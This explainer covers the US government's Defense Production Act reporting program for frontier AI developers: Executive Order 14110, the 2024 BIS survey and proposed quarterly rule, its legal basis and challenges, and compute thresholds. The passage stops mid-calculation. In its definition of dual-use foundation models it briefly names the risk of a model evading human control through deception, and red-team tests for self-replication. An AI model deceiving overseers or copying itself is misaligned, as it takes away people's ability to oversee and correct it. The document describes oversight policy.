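# Quarterly Defense Production Act reporting on frontier AI development in the United States

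## What the reporting program was and how it came about

In 2023 and 2024 the United States government tried to require the developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models to report to it every three months. Developers would have had to describe the models they were training or planned to train, how they protected those models from theft, and what their safety tests had found. The government relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the President direct, finance and survey industry for the national defense. President Joe Biden ordered the reporting on 30 October 2023 in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Commerce Department sent AI companies a compulsory one-time questionnaire in January 2024 and proposed the quarterly schedule that September. President Donald Trump revoked the order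 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before Commerce had issued a final rule, so the quarterly requirement never took effect.

### What the government wanted to know

Companies train and test large models for months before releasing them. During that time, outsiders have no dependable way to learn that a model exists, what it can do, or how well its developer guards it. Officials wanted this information before release. The White House fact sheet *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published the day of the order, says that developers of models that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health must notify the government when training them and share the results of all safety tests by "red teams" (testers who act as adversaries). The stated aim was to make sure that systems were safe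 before companies made them public. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, gave the press the same reason a few months later, as quoted by the law firm Mintz in *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024).

By the time of the September 2024 proposal, officials were justifying the program mostly on defense grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that ran the program, explained its reasoning in the Federal Register (2024), the government's daily journal of rules and notices. BIS wrote that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI models and would need the large general ones to stay competitive. The government therefore needed to know how many US companies were building such models or had the hardware to do so. It also needed to know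 whether the models were reliable enough for uses where an accident could kill someone, and whether they could withstand a cyberattack. Finally, if a developer had found that its model could help an enemy make a weapon, the government wanted to hear about it in time to prepare.

BIS estimated in the same document that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. That is a wide range for an agency that had surveyed the industry seven months earlier, though confidentiality may explain some of the vagueness. BIS also noted that the threshold for models was above all or virtually all models then in use. The program therefore mainly covered the next generation of models, which nobody outside the companies could yet examine.

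Companies had already given the government some information voluntarily. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged to the White House to develop AI safely and openly, according to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data*, and by October, 15 companies had made such commitments. Companies could abandon these pledges, and Congress had no AI statute ready to replace them, but the DPA was already law. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed a new agency to register and license developers, and Senator Charles Schumer was holding briefings to prepare his colleagues to legislate.

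### Weights, compute, clusters and red teams

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers, called *model weights* or parameters, which help determine what output it gives for a given input. Developers set the weights by training the model on an enormous amount of text, images or other data. Their computers repeatedly measure how far the model's output is from the data and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. The finished weights are a set of computer files, and anyone who copies them can run or modify the model without the developer's consent. This is why the government wanted to know who held the weights and how they were protected.

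In its proposal, BIS defined a *training run* broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. The definition covers both the first long pass over the data and later refinement, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which further adjusts the model's weights using people's judgments of its answers.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten such as 10^26. It is easy to confuse with hardware capacity, which is a speed, measured in operations per second. The hardware is a *computing cluster*, which is many machines joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job together. Training compute is roughly the cluster's top speed, times the share of that speed the machines actually achieve, times the number of seconds they run. A developer can work this out before training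 starts, which makes it a convenient trigger for a duty to report plans.

*Red-team testing* is named after exercises in which one side plays the enemy. The White House's 2023 order defines it as organized testing for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with AI developers taking part. Testers look for harmful outputs, unintended behavior, and ways to misuse the system. In its press release on the proposal, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), BIS gave two examples of capabilities these tests look for: assisting in cyberattacks, and making it easier for non-experts to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

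### The dual-use foundation model

The 2023 order attached its duties to companies working on what section 3(k) calls a *dual-use foundation model*. A foundation model, in ordinary usage, is one that learns from a large quantity of data and then serves many different applications; "dual-use" is an older term, from export control, for goods with both civilian and military uses. The order's definition has five parts, and a model must meet all of them:

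1. Its training data are broad. A system that learns only to read X-rays falls outside.
2. It "generally uses self-supervision". In self-supervised training the data supply their own answers (the model guesses the next word of a text, say, and the text shows whether it was right), so nobody has to label millions of examples by hand.
3. It contains at least tens of billions of parameters.
4. It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
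5. It performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to perform at a high level, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

The order illustrates the fifth part with three dangers. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets. It might also evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. Other serious risks count too, because the order introduces the list with "such as".

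Under the definition's final sentence, a model still qualifies even if its developer provides it to users with safeguards that try to block the dangerous capabilities. The definition also covers models that could easily be modified to have those capabilities, and a modest amount of further training can sometimes remove a safeguard or bring out a skill.

The definition is hard to apply before a model is built, though. A developer knows the first four parts when it designs the model, but the fifth concerns performance, which can't be measured until the model exists. The order therefore covers companies developing, or "demonstrating an intent to develop", *potential* dual-use foundation models. It also uses training compute as a stand-in for danger until Commerce chooses a better measure (at first, more than 10^26 operations for most models).

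### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from two groups. Developers had to provide information "on an ongoing basis" about three matters:

- any current or planned training, development or production of dual-use foundation models, including the physical and cybersecurity protections for the training process;
- who owns and who possesses the model weights, and the measures that protect them;
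- the results of red-team tests, with a description of what the company had done to meet safety objectives, such as changes to the model that improved its results.

The third item depended on testing guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, Commerce's standards laboratory, did not have to finish until 270 days after the order, six months after the reports were to begin. Until the guidance was ready, Biden's order required companies to report the results of any tests they had run on a model's potential to help non-state actors with biological weapons, to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, to use software or other tools to affect real or virtual events, or to copy or spread itself. The section did not require companies to run new tests or to wait for approval before training or releasing a model.

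The second group was broader and had less to report. Any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report doing so, along with the cluster's location and total computing power. A firm that only rented out such a cluster would be covered even if it never trained a model.

Two features of the later program do not come from the order's text. BIS chose the quarterly interval in 2024; section 4.2 does not use the word "quarterly". And although the order lists only three subjects for developers to report on, BIS described it as mandating a fourth: other information about safety and reliability, or about activities or risks of concern to national security.

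### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 so that the Truman administration could meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Later administrations have used it for purposes as different as missile production and baby formula deliveries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. Trump used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to control exports of medical goods and increase the supply of critical ones. In October 2026 he invoked part of it again to allow financial incentives for oil production, pipelines and fuel storage, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Government contractors know the law best for its priority orders, which move defense purchases to the front of a supplier's queue. The AI program relied on a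 less well-known provision, section 705, which lets the President require information and reports. The DPA has always had a sunset clause, under which most of its powers lapse on a set date unless Congress extends them.

### The Bureau of Industry and Security

BIS is best known for export controls, the licensing rules that decide which sensitive American goods may go to which foreign buyers. In November 2026, for example, it issued a rule requiring licenses for advanced AI chips bound for data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries, as the law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS also conducts less visible industrial base surveys, which are compulsory questionnaires to companies about their capacity to support the national defense. The Defense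 Department, NASA and other agencies request these surveys, which usually cover employment, supply chains, finances, production and research. Years before the 2023 order, the President had delegated his DPA information power to Commerce, which had passed it on to BIS. The bureau therefore had both the authority and a routine for using it when the order came, though it had less precedent for asking about bioweapons tests.

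### From order to proposal

This history involves five kinds of legal instrument, and much of the outcome depended on which of them the government had completed when the new president took office.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The President | Federal agencies; private companies only through powers that a statute gives the President | A later president, Congress or the courts |
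| Agency survey | An agency with statutory power to demand answers | The companies that receive it, for that set of questions | The agency, Congress or the courts |
| Proposed rule | An agency, which publishes a draft and invites comments | Nobody | The agency, which can withdraw it or simply never finish it |
| Final rule | An agency, normally after considering the comments | Everyone who fits its terms | The agency through a new rulemaking, Congress or the courts |
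| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or over a veto | Everyone who fits its terms | Congress, or the courts if it violates the Constitution |

The day after Biden signed the executive order that first established the reporting program, the law firm Holland & Knight (2023) pointed out that courts could block the order, Congress could modify it, and a new president could abolish it. The firm expected the White House to carry out as much of the order as possible before the 2024 election.

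The 90-day deadline fell on Sunday, 28 January 2024. A normal rulemaking, with a published draft, a comment period and revisions, would hardly fit into that time, and Biden's staff seem to have known this. For cloud companies with foreign customers, the order told Commerce only to *propose* regulations within 90 days, and a law firm's note on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, inferred that those regulations would in all likelihood not be binding by the deadline. For AI developers, the order said that Commerce "shall require" the reports, which it could do immediately through a survey. BIS issued one on Friday, 26 January 2024, to companies that it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. The following Monday, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order*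 (2024) that the administration had used the DPA to compel reports of "vital information, especially AI safety test results".

The 2023 order called for reporting "on an ongoing basis", but BIS's questionnaire, which it later called a pilot, collected only one set of answers. On 11 September 2024, BIS published a proposed rule that would have added a standing quarterly reporting duty to its industrial base survey regulations (15 CFR 702.7). The public had a month to comment. BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump took office and revoked the 2023 order through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

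| Date | Event | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | None directly; Commerce has 90 days to require reports |
| 26 January 2024 | BIS issues the one-time survey | Recipients must answer |
| 11 September 2024 | BIS publishes the proposed quarterly rule | None; a proposal does not bind |
| 11 October 2024 | Comment period ends | None |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | The quarterly duty never takes effect |

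## Finding the legal authority to demand reports

Section 4.2 of the 2023 order required disclosures from private companies, so it needed a power that the Constitution or Congress had given the President. Eight days after Biden signed the order, Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* (2023) predicted that attention would turn in the coming months to whether he could compel those disclosures, but it did not answer the question.

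The government relied on section 705 of the DPA, the Act's broad definition of national defense, and the delegation of the President's power to BIS. Critics disputed the meaning of section 705 and whether safety tests on AI models had enough to do with national defense, but few disputed the delegation.

### The words of section 705(a)

As printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the Defense Production Act allows the President, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to obtain information from any person, require that person to file reports and keep records, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. A regulation could therefore impose the quarterly reporting duty, and "otherwise" is broad enough to cover a questionnaire sent with a covering letter. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration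 of" the Act or of rules and orders under it.

The words "appropriate" and "in his discretion" give the President a good deal of latitude, but "enforcement or the administration" limits him to information that helps carry out this statute. If Commerce is deciding whether to move a military order for transformers to the front of a factory's queue, it has to know what the factory makes, and section 705 plainly allows it to ask. The section less clearly allows officials to question a whole industry before they have decided to do anything with the answers.

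President George H. W. Bush thought the government should not use section 705 of the Defense Production Act to collect industrial data, at least in peacetime. After signing a renewal of the Act in 1992, he said that doing so would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who owned or worked in businesses. Bullock (2024) quotes the remark in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. In 2003 Congress largely settled the point against Bush by adding a sentence stating that the President's authority "includes the authority to obtain information in order to perform industry studies" of the industrial base and its capacity to support the national defense. Congress did not make such studies depend on an emergency or a pending defense order.

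Congress also required the President to issue regulations ensuring that officials use the power only after a "competent authority" has defined the inquiry's scope and purpose, and only if no federal or other responsible agency can already supply adequate and authoritative data. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implements both conditions in its survey regulations, which appear on its *Industrial Base Surveys* page. Before sending a survey, BIS staff must establish its scope and purpose, check them against the bureau's DPA powers, and make sure that the questions do not duplicate adequate and authoritative data already available from a responsible agency.

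The January 2024 survey could meet these conditions easily, since it was one set of questions with one purpose. Meeting them would have been harder under the quarterly rule. BIS proposed to send questions that "must address, but may not be limited to" a list of topics, so a company could not tell from the rule what the limits of the questions were. BIS could have fixed this by defining the scope of each quarter's questions before sending them.

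Duplication was a smaller problem. Bullock notes that leading developers had already promised to share similar information with the US and other governments. If another agency held adequate test results, BIS would have had to get them from that agency. But developers who share voluntarily also choose what to share, so it is hard to call their data authoritative.

### What Congress means by national defense

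In the 1950 Act, "national defense" covered military and atomic energy operations (Mehra, 2025). Congress has since widened the definition at least six times, as Mehra's history and the notes in the U.S. Code show. Mehra's brief, *Executive Orders on AI*, written for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, is the most detailed case against Biden's use of the Act.

| Year | What Congress added |
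|---|---|
| 1953 | Construction, military assistance to foreign nations, stockpiling |
| 1970 | Space |
| 1980 | Energy production |
| 1994 | Emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law |
| 2003 | Protection and restoration of critical infrastructure |
| 2009 | Homeland security; critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations |

The definition also includes "any directly related activity". The 2003 addition, which concerns critical infrastructure, is the most useful for AI. The Act defines critical infrastructure to include "cyber-based" systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model lists almost the same harms, perhaps deliberately.

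When BIS explained national defense in the Federal Register, it quoted only the first sentence of the Act's definition and left out the second, which covers emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. BIS relied instead on the defense industry's need for AI, and on a provision of the Act that links the industrial base's international competitiveness to its ability to support the national defense. This argument is more traditional and fits the sentence on industry studies, but it supports the questions about dangerous capabilities less strongly than the statute allowed.

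### From the President to BIS

Congress gave the section 705 power to the President, and BIS could use it only by delegation. The link is Executive Order 13603, *National Defense Resources Preparedness*, which President Barack Obama signed on 16 March 2012. In Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), another law firm's note, it is the government's "operating manual" for the Act. Three provisions of the order, which the U.S. Code reprints, do the work:

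- Section 104(d)(2) makes Commerce responsible for industry analyses that assess the industrial base's ability to support the national defense, and for recommendations on competitiveness.
- Section 802(a) gives the heads of agencies most of the President's powers under title VII of the Act, which contains section 705, to use in that kind of work.
- Section 802(b)(1) lets them hand those powers on to others in the government.

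Commerce delegated its powers to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which set out its procedures in a 2015 final rule, *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950*. This authority doesn't depend on the 2023 order, so when Trump revoked that order, he withdrew the instruction to collect AI reports but left BIS its general power to survey industries. Trump's March 2026 amendment to Obama's order, *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act*, concerned energy. It lets the Secretary of Energy use a power that Obama had given only to the Secretary of Commerce.

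Section 802 of Obama's order leaves it unclear whether BIS can use subpoenas to enforce its industry surveys. The order expressly delegates the subpoena power in section 705 to Commerce for work under parts II and III, which deal with priority orders and the expansion of supply, and for a yearly report on defense trade. Commerce's industry analyses come under part I. BIS's regulations nevertheless allow it to subpoena a company that ignores a survey. A company could argue that BIS never received the subpoena power for this purpose. The government would answer that section 802(b) only lists what the delegated powers "include", and that Congress provided other means of enforcement. A president who wanted to revive the reporting could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the order that expressly delegates the subpoena power for part I.

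### BIS's case for needing the reports

BIS had the power to demand reports, but it still had to explain why reports on AI models would serve a law about defense production. In the Federal Register, it first described products already in use, including missile launchers that AI made more accurate and radar that used AI to help separate signals from noise. It cited company announcements, including one from Shield AI about AI-piloted flights of an unmanned jet and another from Nvidia and Booz Allen Hamilton about cybersecurity. BIS argued that dual-use foundation models could extend these products to more environments and more types of attack, and that foreign industries and governments were already working to adopt them. It then identified four needs.

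| What the government must do, according to BIS | Information it needs | What it could then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Make the models available to the defense industry | How many companies are developing them, plan to, or have the hardware; what the models are like | Whether to stimulate development or support particular types of model |
| Ensure that the models are safe and reliable | How developers train models to respond to different inputs; safety and reliability tests | How far the defense industry can use a given model |
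| Reduce their vulnerability to cyberattack | Developers' security measures, resources and practices | Which models are secure enough to build into essential products |
| Prepare for hostile use | Dangerous capabilities that developers have identified, including red-team results | Whether to invest in countermeasures or in safeguards against theft and misuse |

The argument depends on reasoning from AI in general to dual-use foundation models. An autopilot or a radar filter is a specialized system that would not meet Biden's definition, and BIS claimed only that the large general models "could" improve such products. In 2024 this was a modest forecast, and an industry study is a reasonable way to test it.

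The number of developers and the amount of hardware fit the Act best. Title III lets the government make loans, commit to purchases and otherwise pay for capacity that the defense industry lacks, and title I lets it move defense orders ahead of others. Officials cannot use either power sensibly unless they know who has the capacity, so a cluster's location and computing power are ordinary industrial base questions. Planned training runs fit nearly as well, because they show what the industry will be able to supply next.

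Reliability tests have a weaker connection to defense. A contractor choosing a model for a missile launcher needs to know how often the model fails. But a military buyer can demand test results as a condition of purchase, and some of a developer's models may never be used in the defense industry. BIS can reasonably respond that it needed to compare the candidate models before anyone bought one. That argument is less convincing for an experimental model that its developer does not intend to sell.

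On security, BIS focused mainly on tampering, since the military cannot rely on a model that an enemy can disable or manipulate. Under Biden's order, companies also had to report how they protected model weights, which is largely a question about theft. A stolen model still works for its owner, but an adversary now has a copy. BIS dealt with that harm under hostile use, where the connection is good enough because a government studying its industrial base has an obvious interest in whether foreign rivals can steal its products.

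The demand for red-team results is the hardest to justify. A test of whether a model helps a non-expert build a biological weapon measures the harm a product might do, whereas an industry study normally measures what an industry can supply. BIS connected the two by arguing that officials must know of a danger to decide whether the industrial base needs investment to counter it. This argument is partly persuasive for biological weapons. Trump and Biden both used the Act to speed up vaccine production during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a warning that some pathogen had become easier to make would help officials choose which drugs to order. Tests for software vulnerabilities are relevant to critical infrastructure, which Congress mentions in the sentence that BIS did not quote. For self-replication, it is hard to name anything that Commerce would buy, stockpile or prioritize. BIS's last topic,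 "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", has no fixed subject, so each question under it would need its own justification.

Biden's wording made the reporting requirement easier to challenge. In the White House text of section 4.2(a), the aim is "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" in accordance with the Act, "including for the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure". "Including" suggests that Biden had other purposes too, and a lawyer for an unwilling company would have pointed to that word.

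### The objection that the Act is for production

Soon after Biden signed the order, several prominent Republicans complained that he was using the DPA unlawfully. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, made the argument formally in its comment on the proposed rule. It argued that the DPA is an emergency statute and that the government should not use it in ordinary times for purposes with no direct connection to defense production.

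Mehra supports the same conclusion with a history of the Act. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower used it to give defense contracts priority and expand the supply of strategic goods. Gerald Ford used it to speed construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, Ronald Reagan for rare earths, fiber optics and microelectronics, and Trump for ventilators and masks. In her view, presidents used the Act properly when they dealt with tangible needs in a crisis. She points out that AI, which earned more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after the order, was not in short supply. She also thinks Trump went too far when he ordered meat-processing plants to stay open, as did Biden when he sped up production of baby formula.

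The claim about emergencies is the easiest to answer, because Congress wrote that the government may act to meet defense requirements "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency", a phrase that Mehra herself quotes. To the claim about production, Bullock replies that presidents of both parties have long used the Act for other purposes. The government relied on it to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001, and to block acquisitions that would have given Chinese companies a stake in American semiconductor firms. The semiconductor example is weak evidence about section 705, because Congress wrote a separate section for foreign acquisitions. The sentence on industry studies is a better reply, because Congress authorized these studies even though they produce only knowledge.

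Mehra's evidence of an improper purpose is also flawed, because it comes from the order's opening sections on purpose and principles, which introduce a document of more than a hundred pages. She quotes passages there on ethical development, the labeling of AI content, fraud, discrimination and disinformation, and concludes that the reports served general social aims. Section 4.2(a), which sets out the reporting duty, refers to the DPA, defense and critical infrastructure. The wider concerns appear in that duty mainly through the definition of red-teaming, which gives discriminatory outputs as one example of the flaws that testers look for.

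BIS gave the critics a better argument when it announced, as FedScoop reported, that the information would be "vital" for making sure that models "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". BIS sounded like a safety regulator there, although the proposed rule contained no such standards and gave it no power to stop a model that failed a test. In the subtitle of the same press release, BIS described its purpose as assessing "defense-relevant capabilities", which is much closer to the language of the Act.

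### The link to "enforcement or administration"

Even if the Act has many uses, one can still ask which of them the reports would help carry out. Mehra thinks that section 705 lets the President collect information only for actions that the Act already permits, and that Biden's reports were better suited to preparing future AI regulation. She thinks courts should follow *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order that President Bill Clinton had based on a procurement law. As she reads the case, a president must show a clear "nexus", or connection, between his order and the statute's purposes, not just a general benefit to the country.

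BIS's list of needs is in effect an attempt to show such a nexus, and because of the 2003 amendment it did not have to identify a particular loan or purchase in advance. The remaining question is whether an unending series of quarterly filings counts as an "industry study". Past surveys under section 705 have typically run for a limited time and led to a long assessment of the industry. BIS assessed the AI industry this way in 1994, according to Bullock. In its regulations, BIS defines a survey as a request for information that supports an assessment of a sector and "the development of a corresponding study". For the quarterly reports, it promised "an ongoing assessment of the AI industry" but did not commit to writing a study.

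Bullock answers that nothing in the Act forbids continuous surveys. The first sentence of section 705(a) supports him, since a power to require reports and the keeping of records suggests a recurring duty more than a single questionnaire. Section 103(b) of Obama's order also supports him, because it directs agencies with defense responsibilities to assess the industrial and technological base "on an ongoing basis", although a president cannot expand a statute by describing it more broadly. Bullock is probably right, but the one-time survey was easier to defend legally. BIS could have strengthened the case for the quarterly version with little extra work by committing to write a study from the answers every year or two.

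### Major questions and *Loper Bright*

Under the *major questions doctrine*, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), judges should hesitate to find that Congress has given an agency a power of extraordinary economic and political significance unless Congress has said so clearly. Mehra argues that the power to require AI reports might be significant enough for the doctrine to apply. Companies would have to hire compliance staff and might release products later. The politics were also unsettled. State legislators introduced 694 AI bills in 45 states in 2024 and enacted 80. She also cites *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the case over President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War, to show that courts do not simply accept a president's view of his own authority.

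The case for economic significance looks weak. BIS estimated in the Federal Register that answering its questions would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, the top of its range, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. BIS may have been too optimistic, but even ten times that amount would be small for companies of this size, and the rule would not have made anyone wait for permission. Political significance is harder to dismiss. Bullock, who defends the rule, suggested that it might be the most significant US AI regulation to date, but also that it required little more of companies than "an e-mail or two" every few months.

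Mehra does, however, expect courts to defer to a president who acts within his own constitutional powers over foreign affairs, as the Supreme Court did in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), which concerned limits on entry to the country. If Trump required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, she thinks the order might well survive, though it would need a concrete connection to defense capabilities, a specific threat and a tangible defense need. She would even let the President require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, which is a heavier burden than filing reports. Her objection is therefore mostly to Biden's purposes, and a new order written around foreign threats would address much of it.

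The law also changed in June 2024, less than three months before BIS published its proposal. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal framework for restricting dangerous AI research, accordingly starts its discussion of administrative law from the requirement that authority must come from Congress. BIS could not have expected a court to accept its view of "industry studies" or "national defense" merely because the view was reasonable.

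The loss would have hurt BIS less than it hurt many agencies. In *Loper Bright*, the Court recognized that Congress sometimes delegates discretion openly, with words such as "appropriate", and that judges must then determine the limits of the delegation and keep the agency within them. Congress used that word in section 705 and added "in his discretion". A court would therefore probably have defined national defense itself but left the President considerable freedom to choose his questions.

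### The First and Fourth Amendments

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are usually more tolerant when the government requires a business to report plain facts. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, decided the week before BIS published its proposal, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The judges thought the state was forcing the companies to take positions on contested subjects.

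Most of what BIS wanted was factual, such as the location of a cluster or the result of a test. But asking which "risks" concern national security means asking for a company's opinion, and BIS would have been legally safer asking for data and documents. Confidentiality would also have helped distinguish BIS's reports from California's, which were meant to be published. Bans raise harder problems than reporting to BIS, which leaves a company free to publish. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects model algorithms, though not weights, and that classifying AI research as secret would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning a ban on speech before it occurs.

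The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches. In the leading case on reporting demands, *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's power to demand special reports from companies. Under that decision, an agency must have authority to make the inquiry, its demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. BIS's specific questions would easily have passed this test if section 705 covered them. The open-ended topic might have been too indefinite, depending on what BIS eventually asked. Section 705 also permits inspections of premises, which would call for more safeguards, but BIS did not propose inspections.

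### Why no court decided

No court ruled on whether section 705 supports AI reporting. A suit would probably have had to come from one of the few companies that owed reports, and in October 2024 Bullock found none that seemed inclined to sue. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected to mandatory reporting itself, though both asked BIS to change or limit it. Anthropic wanted to report twice a year instead of quarterly, with more time to answer, adjusted definitions and secure handling of its answers. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security and use it only for the purpose in section 4.2(a). Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which left no quarterly duty to challenge.

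Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, wrote in 2021 that section 705 "is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong". He also predicted that using it to question AI companies would meet with "challenge and controversy". It did prove controversial, but no one challenged it in court, so the legal question was never decided. On balance, the arguments favor the government on developers, hardware and security, but leave real doubt about some red-team questions.

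### Why foreign cloud customers came under a different law

Section 4.2 of the 2023 order contained a separate scheme for foreigners who rent American computers. Biden directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that might be useful for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to verify their customers' identities. Biden based these rules on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat control transactions in which foreigners have an interest.

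Obama had already declared the emergency in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity, and Trump had extended the government's response to cloud services on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. Biden's order took its definitions of cloud products and foreign persons from Trump's order. Biden reported the new steps to the Speaker of the House, as IEEPA requires, in a letter the White House sent with the order. He cited IEEPA for the foreign cloud rules and did not mention the domestic reports.

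IEEPA would have been a poor fit for domestic developers. When an American company trains a model on its own machines, there may be no foreign party to the transaction and so nothing for the law to control. When Lawfare, a publication on national security law, considered whether a president could order the vetting of AI models, it dismissed IEEPA fairly quickly and treated the DPA as the more serious candidate. But it said the President's authority would be hard to assess until the Trump administration explained its view of the law.

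The DPA would have been an awkward basis for the cloud rules. Section 705 reaches "any person", so BIS could perhaps have asked cloud companies about their foreign customers as part of a study of computing capacity. But a foreign firm that rents a cluster for a month is hardly part of the American industrial base. Biden's order would also have required cloud companies to stop a foreign reseller from offering their services if it refused to report its customers' training runs. Commerce can forbid that sort of dealing under IEEPA, but section 705 only lets it collect information.

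A cloud company could have had to report its own large cluster under the DPA, as part of the industrial base, and a foreign customer's training run on the same machines under IEEPA, as a possible threat. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from Bullock's institute, LawAI, counts both laws among the government's most promising existing authorities for overseeing advanced AI, but concludes that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation.

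## Deciding which companies must report

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the President question "any person", which is far too many people for a quarterly duty. BIS narrowed the group mostly with numbers. Under the text it proposed in the Federal Register, a "covered U.S. person" would have had to notify BIS of either of two activities, whether under way or planned for the next six months:

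- conducting any AI model training run that uses more than 10^26 computational operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster that can theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training, and whose machines communicate over data center networking faster than 300 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

BIS called these "applicable activities". Its introduction to the rule mentions training runs for dual-use foundation models, but the regulation itself refers to "any AI model", so a weather model of that size would have counted too. This would have spared developers from guessing before training whether a model would turn out dangerous enough to meet the order's definition. Most of the questions BIS planned to send afterwards were about dual-use foundation models.

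The White House order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. BIS left these models to a separate survey. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard choice for AI training in 2024, could perform 10^23 operations in about three days, so the lower threshold could apply to university laboratories and small biotechnology firms. The general threshold would probably have covered no biological models. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* (floating-point operations), a list the research institute compiled in mid-2025, includes none, although its cutoff is a tenth of BIS's.

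### Who is a covered U.S. person

BIS defined a covered U.S. person as any of the following:

- a US citizen or lawful permanent resident;
- an entity organized under the laws of the United States or any jurisdiction within it, including the entity's foreign branches;
- any individual located in the United States.

The entity need not be a business. BIS's definition of "company" extends to academic institutions, research centers and other organized groups.

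A foreign branch is legally part of the company that owns it, while a foreign subsidiary is a separate company, usually organized under the law of the country where it operates. Because BIS had mentioned branches but not subsidiaries, the law firm Steptoe (2024) inferred that subsidiaries were not covered. An American developer could then train a model through a Norwegian subsidiary and argue that it had nothing to report. If engineers in California had run the job, BIS could answer that they and the parent company were covered persons who had conducted the run themselves. But BIS did not define "conducting", and it would have been safer to include any subsidiary that a US company controls.

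The definition covers more individuals than BIS can have needed. Read literally, it might require an American engineer at a French laboratory to e-mail BIS about her employer's training run. It also excludes a foreign company that has an office in the United States but is not organized under US law, even though it covers everyone who works in that office.

### Working out the size of a training run

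Developers can estimate training compute in advance with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To process one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per parameter. BIS's note on counting fits this rule because it counts a combined multiplication and addition as two operations. A developer that counted the pair as one would halve its total.

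Suppose a company plans a model with 400 billion parameters. If it trains the model on 40 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations,

and it has no run to report. If it uses 45 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.5 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^26 operations,

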